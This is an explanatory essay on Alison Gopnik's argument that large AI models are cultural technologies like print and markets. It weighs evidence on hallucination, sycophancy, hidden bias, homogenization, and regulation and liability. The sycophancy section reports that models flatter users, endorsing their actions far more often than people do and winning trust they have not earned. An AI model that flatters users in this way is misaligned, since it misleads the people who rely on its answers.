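# Alison Gopnik on which AI risks matter: misinformation, bias and institutional norms

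## What does Gopnik mean by calling AI a cultural technology?

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist and philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term "cultural technologies" for technologies that let people learn from what other people know. She includes writing, print, libraries, internet search and large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on vast amounts of human-made text, images or video so that they can predict and generate more of the same. Gopnik argues that people look for the risks of AI in the wrong place because they mistake what kind of thing it is. Public debate often treats a large model as an early form of artificial mind.

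Gopnik came to AI through her research on children. For forty years she has studied how babies and toddlers learn so much about the world from so little evidence. In an interview with the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2025), *What if AI is not actually intelligent?*, she said that for twenty years she had also worked with computer scientists on what a machine would need to learn as a child does. The models that made AI famous do not learn that way, and her account of them starts from this difference.

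### From speech to search engines

All technologies are cultural in the loose sense that people hand them down. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), one of Gopnik's later co-authors, reserves the term "cultural technology" in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* for a technology that changes how people hand things down, as writing, printing and sound recording did. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, treat this as separate from how much a technology matters. Steam and electricity changed culture without being cultural technologies, while Wikipedia is a new cultural technology whose effects may be limited.

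Gopnik's series of cultural technologies begins with speech. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes how each step changes information and how far it spreads. Language compresses information into a code. Writing loses some of the richness of speech but reaches readers in other places and centuries. Print lets many people receive the same text at the same time. As texts multiply, indexes, catalogues, libraries and search engines help people find the right page.

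Gopnik includes pictures in the series too, and thinks they get too little attention. She told Eagleman that so-called vision models rely on the pictures people have put on the internet and do not see anything. She dates the largest recent change to around 2000, before large models existed, when film, print and television all became digital within a few years (her examples are *Toy Story*, the PDF and high-definition TV). Anyone could then copy their contents endlessly and send them anywhere instantly. After that, she said, new ways of searching and summarizing all this material were bound to follow.

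Gopnik doesn't mean the term as a put-down, because a cultural technology strengthens people's ability to learn from earlier generations. Following anthropologists such as Joseph Henrich, she regards that ability as the main reason for humans' evolutionary success.

### How a model learns from text and from ratings

Developers first collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. A training program breaks the text into words or pieces of words, hides what comes next, has the model guess, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the true continuation becomes more probable. It does this billions of times. The model ends up with an estimate of how likely any passage is, built from one next-word guess after another:

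P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a word, and the upright bar means "given the words before it". Training looks for the settings that make the collected text as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. When a user types a prompt, the model draws a continuation from the text it estimates would follow those words. Shalizi also stresses smoothing, which means that the model treats contexts that look different but behave alike as if they were the same. This lets it give a sensible answer to a question that isn't in its training text.

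Developers then train the model on human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and developers adjust it to give more answers like the ones rated well. Farrell and colleagues put the number of these paid raters in the tens of thousands. Users then add their own knowledge when they work out how to phrase a request to get a useful answer.

Gopnik says that a model summarizes what other people know because people supply the text, the ratings and the questions. Farrell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. In their account, that person is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the drafts.

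The second part of the argument is that training on text leaves out the search for truth, in which a child or a scientist acts on the world and changes a belief when the result contradicts it. Yiu and colleagues distinguish this from the faithful transmission of what others think, which is what predicting text does. To test the difference, they asked 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several language models to solve practical problems without the usual tool. One problem was to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The choices were a coffee lid, which goes with coffee but does not help, a plant pot, which looks wrong but would work, and a succulent. Children chose the workable object 85 percent of the time and adults 96 percent. The models were almost as good as people at saying which objects belong together, but they were much worse at choosing the workable one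 and tended to pick the lid.

That result concerns models from early 2023, so it is not a reliable guide to the systems of late 2026. In an interview recorded in October 2025, *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (Cowen, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, could already prove some theorems and make small scientific discoveries that were not on the internet. Gopnik replied that human texts contain patterns of reasoning as well as facts, and that the models find those patterns and reproduce them in new cases. This reply is coherent, but it stretches the word "summary" a long way, because a proof that no one had written down is not a summary of anything in the ordinary sense. Improvements also come increasingly from refining models for specific tasks after the initial training,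 according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a news story on that year's International AI Safety Report. These points weaken Gopnik's account of what the models can do with their raw material more than her account of where it came from.

### Who knows more, a person or the library?

Gopnik likes to ask whether she or the Berkeley university library knows more. The library obviously contains far more knowledge than she could ever hold in her head, she told Eagleman, but it is not the sort of thing that knows. Gopnik does know things, and consulting the library is one way she comes to know them. In her view, treating a large model as a knower is what philosophers call a category mistake, like asking what colour a number is.

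She used the same comparison when Cowen said that GPT-5 would beat a very good lawyer on a typical query. She answered that the written legal code also contains more law than any lawyer could remember, and nobody thinks the code is a lawyer. Cowen then said that he had made up a new economics problem and watched the model beat most human economists at it. The library comparison fails here, because no library holds the answer to a question that nobody has asked before. Farrell and colleagues concede part of this, writing that models do more than catalogues and search engines because they can also reorganize and reconstruct the material, such as by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphor or ornate prose into plain language.

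### The golem and stone soup

Gopnik uses two old stories to explain why the choice of category matters. *The Golem vs. Stone Soup* (Gopnik, 2024), her invited talk at the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS, is named after them.

In the golem story, a rabbi in Prague makes a clay figure and brings it to life by magic to defend the community. In the versions Gopnik has in mind, the golem runs mad and causes chaos. She told Eagleman that such stories are far older than the Industrial Revolution and never end well. She thinks much talk about AI, including among the people who build it, is the golem story retold with computers.

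In the second story, visitors come to a village and ask for food, but the villagers say they have none to spare. The visitors say they will make soup from stones, and start boiling a few in a pot of water. They say an onion and a carrot would make it even better, and a villager finds some. The villagers go on to add barley, buttermilk and a chicken, and everyone marvels at the wonderful soup made only from stones. In Gopnik's modern version, the visitors are technology executives who promise to make general intelligence from a few algorithms. They say data would make it better, so computer users give them writing and pictures for free. It still gives stupid answers, so people are hired to rate them, some in Kenyan villages for very little money. Then the users learn to ask their questions more cleverly, and they are amazed at what the executives have made from a few algorithms.

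Gopnik calls the stone soup story both debunking and positive, since the soup is real and richer than anything one villager could have cooked.

The two stories suggest different dangers. A golem is dangerous because of what it does once it is awake, so people worry about whether it will obey and whether anyone can stop it. Soup has no intentions, so any harm comes from what went into the pot, from who owns the pot and who gets paid, or from diners who trust the cook too much. Gopnik made part of this argument herself when she told Eagleman that the soup tastes like what people have put in it, including racism and falsehood. At a talk to film-makers and writers in Los Angeles, reported by the John Templeton Foundation, she called the golem story "a distraction from the real worries". Several listeners were unconvinced and told the reporter that she might be underestimating systems that already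 influence life-and-death decisions.

A story cannot show which of the two pictures is right. Stone soup fits the way developers gather text and ratings very well. It fits less well when someone has connected a model to a bank account or a laboratory and told it to carry out a task, and Gopnik allows that more agent-like AI systems may come. In her July 2026 essay, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, she added a third figure to the golem and the soup, a digital child.

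### From a newspaper column to *Science*

By 2017, Gopnik was writing about children's learning as a model for AI. She brought the idea of AI as a cultural technology to a wide public in her *Wall Street Journal* column of 16 July 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Late that year she restated it for psychologists in a presidential column for the Association for Psychological Science, *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*. She wrote that systems such as GPT-3 "summarize and 'crowd-source' knowledge rather than creating it", and that asking whether one of them is intelligent is like asking whether a Google search "knows" the answer. That column already contains most of the later argument, including the remark that earlier media worked only because people also invented institutions to govern them.

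Yiu and colleagues published the first scholarly version of the idea in May 2023 and tied it to experiments. By then Gopnik's colleagues had a nickname for it, "Gopnikism", which Shalizi thinks he coined in late 2022 or early 2023. In March 2025 he and Gopnik published the fullest version in *Science* with the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist James Evans. The four contributed equally.

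The golem, soup and library comparisons are Gopnik's own, but she credits a second set to her co-authors Farrell and Evans. These compare models with social technologies, which are institutions such as markets, bureaucracies and elections that condense what many people know or want into a usable summary. She explained markets to Eagleman by contrasting them with barter. A person who has two turnips and wants beads must bargain separately with each possible partner, while a price replaces those bargains with a single number for billions of people at once. Farrell and colleagues take this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that buyers and producers can act sensibly on a price without understanding the economy behind it. Election results similarly summarize opinions, and official statistics summarize populations.

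Gopnik and her three co-authors call these summaries lossy because they leave out information and no one can reconstruct the original from them. The omissions can do harm. Central banks, they write, reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instability behind the 2008 crisis was building. The comparison with prices also changes the picture suggested by Gopnik's original comparison with libraries. A reader who doubts a summary can check it in a library, which keeps each book whole and under its author's name, but a price keeps no such record of its sources. A large model that answers from its training alone is closer to a price in this respect, and a user usually cannot tell whose knowledge went into the answer or what was left out.

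Gopnik thinks AI matters more, not less, because it is a cultural technology like the library. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues write that the label "increases rather than decreases" the potential impact of large models, because print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Gopnik told Cowen that anyone who gets a kitten brings a genuinely intelligent agent into the world, and the world probably does not change much, whereas the arrival of print changed it radically.

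The kitten example is a weak answer to people who fear machines far more capable than any animal or person, since they aren't worried about one more ordinary agent. Cultural technologies also don't always have large effects, as the paper's example of Wikipedia shows, and according to the paper, nobody yet knows whether large models will have as much effect as print. But if Gopnik is right to call AI a cultural technology, then print and markets, which remade whole societies without having intentions, are the precedents to use in planning for it.

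## Which dangers does she expect from AI models, and what does the evidence show?

Gopnik bases her list of dangers on the problems that followed earlier cultural technologies. In her own talks and columns since 2022, she has stressed that cheap media spread falsehood as easily as truth, that people too readily believe what they see in writing, and that a summary of what people think includes their prejudices. The worry that AI will make culture more uniform comes mainly from a paper she co-wrote with Farrell, Shalizi and Evans. The four write that print, markets and bureaucracies "all provoked justified concerns" about misinformation, bias and homogenization.

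### Misinformation

Gopnik expects falsehoods from AI models partly because developers train them to summarize what people have said and to please raters, not to find the truth. She also expects them because people use any cheap medium to spread lies as well as ideas. She told Eagleman that nailing a paper to a church door was as ordinary in Luther's time as putting up a Post-it note, and that his ideas were disruptive because he printed them.

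Her favourite precedent is the pamphlet trade of the late eighteenth century, when, she says, almost anyone could find a press and distribute a pamphlet. American readers got Thomas Paine's *Common Sense*. Citing the historian Robert Darnton, she says most pamphlets in France were libel, lies and soft-core pornography, and she thinks they contributed to the worst of the French Revolution.

Darnton's research supports the claim that ideas and filth circulated together better than it supports the claim that technology was responsible. In *The Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* (1995), he showed that booksellers sold Voltaire and pornography under the same trade name, "philosophical books". They sold these books in secret because the royal censors had banned them, and much of the stock came from foreign presses. Censorship, as well as cheap printing, therefore shaped this market.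 Historians also disagree about the market's effects. Simon Burrows argued in *Blackmail, Scandal and Revolution* (2006) that few of the obscene libels against Marie Antoinette reached French readers before 1789.

Gopnik told Eagleman that "let them eat cake" was a "meme" from this pamphlet underground. She is right that there is no good evidence that Marie Antoinette said it, but the pamphlets are probably not the source. In his *Confessions*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau writes of an unnamed "great princess" who recommended brioche for peasants without bread. He wrote that part in the 1760s, when Marie Antoinette was a child in Austria. Historians know of no pamphlet from the Revolution that attributes the line to her, and the printed attributions they have found are from decades after her death.

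Large models also generate falsehoods of their own. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI researchers showed mathematically that ordinary training on text leads to errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. They compared writing an answer with the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid. A model that can't reliably judge answers will also make mistakes when writing them. For example, it may have seen thousands of birthdays and still have no pattern from which to work out the birthday of someone it has barely read about. Gopnik's remark that the soup tastes of what people put in it doesn't account for errors that arise from accurate text.

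The same researchers point out that a model which always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. How often a model states falsehoods therefore depends partly on whether it answers when it is unsure, and the usual tests reward answering. If a model has a one in four chance of being right, and only correct answers affect the score, at one point each, guessing earns 0.25 points on average and abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer also loses a point, guessing loses half a point on average (0.25 − 0.75), so abstaining is better. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, also criticized tests for rewarding guesses when it launched a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. At the launch, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question falsely than correctly.

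The firm's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues explain in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the questions are deliberately hard, and the model must answer without web search or documents. The testers then take only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as the share of these on which it gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or none:

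hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted)

Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. The one with a rate of 59 percent gives false answers to about 24 of the other 40, while the one with a rate of 4 percent gives fewer than two. The Decoder, a technology news site, says a high rate shows overconfidence rather than ignorance.

| Model | Results published | Benchmark version | Hallucination rate |
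|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 1 | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | late 2025 | 1 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | late 2025 | 1 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1 | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 1.1 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | fall 2026 | 1.1 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | fall 2026 | 1.1 | 4% |

The 2025 figures come from The Decoder. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which put OpenAI's previous flagship at 92 percent. The figure for GPT-6 Astra's successor comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the change from 51 to 59 percent may not be a real increase.

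A model can have a low rate without refusing nearly everything. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones, was 54. With its rate of 11 percent, that implies about 59 correct answers in every 100 and only about five wrong ones. Farrell and colleagues called hallucination "endemic" because models have no conception of truth and falsity, though they allowed that developers could reduce it. The word still describes what training on text produces, but the newest results are evidence against hallucination being a fixed property of large models. They also show that some models have a usable signal of when they are likely to be wrong. That is less than the ability Gopnik has in mind, which is to go out and check whether something is true.

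People can also use models to mislead on purpose. A political campaign, for example, can cheaply make an ad with a fake video of an opponent. It is doubtful that such ads change many votes. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 real ads, mostly from the 2016 presidential campaign, in 59 randomized experiments with about 34,000 Americans. On average, an ad moved vote choice by less than one percentage point. The ads predate the AI boom, and a convincing fake could work differently from an ordinary attack ad. But cheaper production doesn't by itself make an ad more persuasive, and Gopnik's pamphlet comparison assumes an effect on the public that is hard to find in modern elections.

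### Misplaced trust

Gopnik often cites Socrates, who complains about writing in Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*. In a 2023 talk that Brown describes in *Rethinking AI*, she quoted his complaint that written words seem intelligent, but if you question them "they go on telling just the same thing forever". She draws from it the worries that a reader can't argue with a book and that people will believe things merely because someone wrote them down. In her column for the Association for Psychological Science, she added that "he was right".

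Socrates' first worry doesn't literally fit a chatbot, because a user can ask it for reasons, raise an objection and get a different answer. But Socrates wanted dialogue because a good partner exposes mistakes, and a chatbot may instead agree too easily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how 11 models and human advisers responded to people describing what they had done. The models endorsed the users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments, about 1,600 participants also trusted the flattering answers more and rated them as better. This is close to Gopnik's point about pleasing text. It also reverses Socrates' complaint, because the ability to answer back can itself win trust that the answers don't deserve.

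Socratic questioning also starts from what the other person mistakenly believes. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and their team tested 24 language models on 13,000 questions about the difference between facts and beliefs (Stanford University, 2025). Even the most powerful models often failed to recognize that a person held a false belief. When a user states a false belief and asks what he or she believes, a model may correct the fact instead of answering the question. A tutor or doctor who did this would have trouble finding out where a student or patient had gone wrong. The result also complicates Gopnik's view that models summarize what people think, since in this test they handled facts better than beliefs. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

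*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports the largest test of AI answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. About a third of all answers had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, says that assistants misrepresented the news in 45 percent of cases, which is a little too strong because the count includes answers with missing or misleading sources.

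Unlike the hallucination benchmark, this study tested assistants that could search the web, so access to good sources did not solve the problem. It measured the quality of the answers, not how many people believed them. Sourcing errors can also erode trust, a different danger from the excessive belief that worried Socrates. If an assistant attributes a false statement to a broadcaster, a reader who discovers the mistake may blame the broadcaster, even though its journalists got the story right. Someone who learns that a fluent, footnoted answer can be wrong may also come to distrust accurate ones.

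### Inherited prejudice

In the same column, Gopnik argued that because people can be "biased, gullible, racist, sexist, and irrational", any summary of what they have thought inherits those flaws, whether it is an old wives' tale, a library or an AI model. The joint paper adds that earlier social technologies, such as bureaucracies and markets, sort people into categories that often contain oppressive assumptions. Officials can apply these categories without holding the prejudices that shaped them.

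Developers try to remove prejudice after the initial training, and modern chatbots usually reject openly racist or sexist statements. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether eight models trained to avoid bias still made stereotyped associations. They adapted a method from psychology in which people reveal associations that they would deny if asked. In one task, the model had to pair each word in a list with one of two names that suggest different groups. In another, it had to choose between two people for different roles, such as leading a workshop on management or one on weddings. Across race, gender, religion and health, the researchers found widespread stereotypes that matched those in society, including links between race and criminality and between gender and science.

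This supports Gopnik's mechanism, but a forced choice between two names reveals even a slight preference, which a model might not express in ordinary conversation. Such a preference matters more when an employer uses a model to rank applicants, because ranking is a series of such choices.

Later training seems to reduce open prejudice more than hidden prejudice. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked what the writer was like, what job would suit the writer, and whether the writer should be convicted of a crime. The models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, models trained with human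 feedback gave much more positive descriptions, but their judgments about dialect did not improve in the same way, so the training widened the gap between open and hidden prejudice.

The hidden stereotypes were also more negative than any that experiments had recorded among people. If that result is right, a model can have a stronger prejudice than the average of its sources, so "inherits" is too mild a word. The models in both studies are now at least a year old, so the size of these effects in late 2026 is uncertain.

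### A more uniform culture

To illustrate how predictable language models are, Gopnik describes a four-year-old who saw the clock on Berkeley's bell tower and wondered why it was so high. He decided that someone had put it there so that children couldn't reach it and break it. GPT-3's answer, from a 2020 language model, was that the clock was there to tell the time. "Predictability is the whole point of these models," Gopnik wrote. She told Eagleman that developers can get more varied answers by "turning up the temperature", a setting that makes the output more random, but that this adds nonsense along with novelty.

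Farrell and colleagues argue that large models tend to be most accurate on what is common in their data and least accurate on what is rare or new, because developers design them to work well on average. They think this might worsen the homogenization that the sociologist Max Weber feared from markets and bureaucracies.

A simple example shows where variety disappears. Suppose that 100 people write a metaphor for time, and that 60 choose a river, 25 a thief, ten a teacher and five a snail. A model that reproduces these proportions exactly loses no variety, since five users in 100 still get the snail. Lowering the temperature to one half squares each probability and then rescales them all so that they add up to 100 percent. The second-to-last column shows what happens if a second model learns from the first one's output and developers lower its temperature in the same way. The last column shows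 what happens if a model always gives the most likely answer.

| Metaphor | People | Temperature of one half | Second model | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 60% | 82.8% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Thief | 25% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Teacher | 10% | 2.3% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Snail | 5% | 0.6% | 0.005% | 0% |

The snail falls from one answer in 20 to about one in 20,000, although no one decided to remove it. The example also shows a gap in the joint paper's argument. Lower accuracy about rare things is a fault, but it doesn't make everyone's answers alike. Answers become alike only if something favours common ones beyond their real share, such as a low sampling temperature or raters who prefer familiar-sounding answers.

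Real models do seem to favour them heavily. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 requests from real users that were open-ended enough to have many good answers, and studied more than 70 models. In one test they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Each model repeated itself, and models from different companies often gave similar answers, so switching chatbots may add little variety.

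That study measured what models write, which people can ignore or rewrite. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, tested what people do with a model's suggestions. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories resembled one another more. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the model, even though it made the collection less varied. The study used a single short task, so it can't show whether a culture becomes more uniform over the years.

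Farrell and colleagues consider this outcome uncertain. They contrast Weber with John Stuart Mill, who thought that trade would expose people to other ways of life. They suggest that developers could build "society-like" groups of models, in which models that represent different perspectives debate each other and form new combinations. Models might also find gaps between fields of expertise that no one person could see. The results from Jiang and colleagues are a problem for the debate proposal, because models that already give the same answers have little to debate unless developers first make them different.

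However, models may still be able to produce the missing variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) traced part of the sameness to human feedback training, which makes rare answers less likely because raters tend to prefer typical text. They changed only the request, asking, for example, for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each instead of one joke. In creative writing tasks, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did.

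## How were earlier media kept in check, and what does she want for AI?

Gopnik thinks people made print reasonably trustworthy by building institutions around it. She told Eagleman that the French pamphleteers' lies did not go on indefinitely because, with all new cultural technologies, people have developed "systems for keeping them under control". Speech has a moral rule against lying. Newspapers had editors who decided what was true and worth telling readers, and print had journalism schools, libel laws and copyright. Her column for the Association for Psychological Science adds fact-checkers, librarians and the shaming of liars. She expects AI to need its own mix of rules and institutions, because each earlier medium did.

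Farrell and colleagues add checks on social technologies to the list, including election law, deposit insurance and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They are also more guarded about how well such checks work, writing that the institutions "had varied effectiveness and required continual revision" and came about only through long efforts by people inside and outside the industries.

Gopnik also likes to compare AI with household wiring. Around 1900, she told Eagleman, people proposed putting electricity into wooden houses, though they knew it could start fires. Some houses burned down. Wiring became safe because of "code", a thick book of electrical rules. She considers that book as important an invention as electricity.

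### When the checks arrived

Both Gopnik and the joint paper refer to eighteenth-century advances in printing technology. But according to Philip Gaskell's *A New Introduction to Bibliography* (1972), the wooden hand press changed little between 1500 and 1800, and steam presses came only after the French Revolution. Cheap pamphlets are much older. Luther's supporters flooded Germany with them in the 1520s, and the London bookseller George Thomason collected about 22,000 pamphlets and newsbooks between 1640 and 1661. People therefore lived with cheap printed falsehood for centuries before most of the checks on Gopnik's list existed.

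Libel law is an exception, because it is older than print. For much of its history, it protected rulers from their critics more than it protected readers from lies. An English statute of 1275 already punished false stories about the country's great men. In the early seventeenth century, the royal court of Star Chamber treated even a true statement as criminal if it damaged the government's reputation. Parliament did not give juries the power to decide what counted as libel until 1792.

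Parliament passed the first copyright statute in 1710, 234 years after William Caxton set up England's first press. London booksellers pushed for it because they had lost their monopolies when book licensing lapsed in 1695. Mark Rose shows in *Authors and Owners* (1993) that they argued their case in the name of authors.

Journalism schools opened about 75 years after the first cheap daily newspapers appeared in the 1830s. The University of Missouri opened one in 1908 after the state's newspaper editors lobbied for it. Columbia's opened in 1912 with money from Joseph Pulitzer, whose *New York World* had been notorious for sensational stories. *Time* employed fact-checkers from its launch in 1923. *The New Yorker* followed in 1927, after it published an error-filled profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay and her mother threatened to sue.

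Safety rules for electricity came much faster. Thomas Edison opened his Manhattan power station in 1882, and the first national electrical code appeared in 1897. Fire insurers had begun writing local rules before the station opened, and they worked on the national code with engineers, manufacturers and architects. According to the Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States*, only about 8 percent of American homes had electricity in 1907. Gopnik's story of wooden houses in 1900 has the order slightly wrong, since the code came before most homes were wired.

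The delays range from 15 years to more than two centuries, partly because of who bore the losses. Insurers paid for every fire, so they could count their losses and had the money to reduce them. A false pamphlet harms each reader only a little, so none of them has much reason to hire a fact-checker. If the same is true of AI, people will develop checks first for harms to anyone with money and lawyers, and much later for a general decline in what people can believe.

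Chatbots also came into everyday use around the world within about three years, before most rules for them existed, which reversed the order that worked for electricity. But libel and copyright law already exist, and courts can apply them to a new technology.

### Permits and editors

Gopnik makes her demands for AI in her own talks and interviews. The joint paper describes many of the same problems but does not include these demands.

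| Older check | What Gopnik wants for AI | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and safety codes | Regulation through legislatures | EU labeling duties, voluntary US commitments |
| Editors and fact-checkers | Similar checks on AI answers | Occasional tests by outsiders |
| Libel law | Liability for misinformation | A German ruling under challenge, US suits pending |
| Copyright | Payment for creators | Conflicting US rulings, a $1.5 billion settlement |
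| None that she names | Limits on concentrated control | No general limit on owning large models |
| Teaching children to read and calculate | Teaching when to distrust a model | No common curriculum |

Gopnik told the John Templeton Foundation that AI companies should have to deal with regulations, just as people who want to open a hot-dog stand do, and that "regulation has to come through the legislative process". The history she cites only partly supports that emphasis on legislatures. Insurers and engineers wrote the electrical code before cities and states made it law, magazines created fact-checking, and judges developed much of libel law. Legislatures did more to control markets. Congress created deposit insurance in 1933 and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, after a stock market crash and thousands of bank failures.

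The hot-dog stand comparison also fits awkwardly with Gopnik's view that AI is like print. England once required a licence to publish a book, and the end of that requirement in 1695 was a milestone for press freedom. An essay in the Ripon Forum argues along these lines that AI design and output are forms of expression that deserve the highest First Amendment protection. That claim goes too far if it would also protect a company from being held responsible for false medical advice, but requiring a permit to generate text does raise a free-expression problem that a food permit does not. Gopnik has not said whether she wants AI companies to need permission in advance, as a hot-dog stand does, or to face penalties afterwards, as a newspaper does.

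The European Union has passed the kind of legislation she asks for. Its AI Act requires developers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, sound, video and text, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, although in 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The law accepts an editor in place of a label, much as Gopnik would. However, labelling a text as AI-written doesn't show readers whether it is true.

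The United States has relied on voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence from September. To implement it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, the White House said on 3 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, whereas the insurers behind the electrical code stood to lose money if the wiring was bad. The White House has also asked Congress to override state AI laws.

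In the 2023 talk that Brown describes, Gopnik said that AI needs fact-checking mechanisms like those that developed around print. A magazine can check an article once before thousands of people read it, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. If it gives a billion answers a day, checking one in a thousand would mean a million checks, which would take 20,000 people doing 50 each. Developers already pay tens of thousands of people to rate answers, so that number is not absurd. Sampling would show how often a model is wrong and on which subjects, though it would not stop any particular falsehood from reaching a user. The broadcasters who tested AI assistants on the news sampled answers this way on a small scale.

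It also matters who employs the checkers. *the fragmentation of truth* (2026), an essay on the legal blog Balkinization, argues that fact-checkers who work with platforms become "serfs", precarious workers for the companies they are supposed to monitor. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper, warns against treating AI as a better judge than people and favors many human intermediaries who can dispute one another's findings. Newspapers came to check each other in a way that is closer to this than to a single official fact-checker. Gopnik has not said who should do the checking or pay for it.

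### Liability for false statements

Gopnik wants legal frameworks, similar to libel law, that make clear who is responsible for misinformation. Libel law helps only when a false statement harms someone's reputation. An invented fact about vaccines or the French Revolution usually libels no one, so even a perfect libel law for AI would cover only a small part of what worries her.

A German court has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). Google is contesting the ruling.

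American law is harder on plaintiffs. Since a 1964 Supreme Court decision, public officials, and later other public figures, have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This rule is hard to apply to a model if Gopnik is right that a model is not the sort of thing that knows. If no person saw a model's statement before the user did, a court must ask what the company knew about its system.

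The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is testing the point in a lawsuit over statements by Google's AI tools. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to have the case thrown out. The suit can now go forward, but the ruling does not decide who is right. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) calls Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice "sensational", because it involves a chatbot that, in the words of the article's subtitle, "allegedly rats out its maker". Such evidence would be weak on its own, since a model that invents facts about Starbuck can also invent facts about Google.

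An earlier case shows how two of Gopnik's remedies can work against each other. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, and the journalist had not believed the claim. As people learn to distrust a model, its developer may find it easier to argue that no reasonable person took its statements as fact.

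Other suits use the law on physical injury. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If such claims succeed, injury law will cover misinformation that libel law can't, but only where someone can show that it caused an injury.

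Liability could also give insurers the role they had with electricity, because an insurer that pays for false answers has a reason to demand safer systems. But according to a July headline in Claims Journal, interest is growing in AI exclusions, clauses that leave AI risks out of a policy. Insurers have little reason to write safety codes for risks they exclude. Gopnik has not said whether the developer, the business that offers the chatbot or the user who repeats a falsehood should pay, or how careless they must have been.

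### Creators against distributors

Gopnik credits Henry Farrell with the point that cultural technologies put the people who create information in conflict with those who distribute it. Each side needs the other. She told Eagleman that there isn't much point in writing a book without a publisher, and that a publisher is nothing without writers. But each side makes more money when the other charges less.

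Local newspapers once had what she called a "strange equilibrium", in which classified ads and weather reports paid for investigative journalism and arts criticism. Once everything was digital, readers could get the ads and weather elsewhere, and the journalism lost its funding. Farrell and colleagues think that large models worsen the conflict because they process all the available information at once and belong to a few owners. An AI summary may satisfy a reader who would otherwise have visited the site that did the reporting. If the site closes, the model has less new reporting to summarize.

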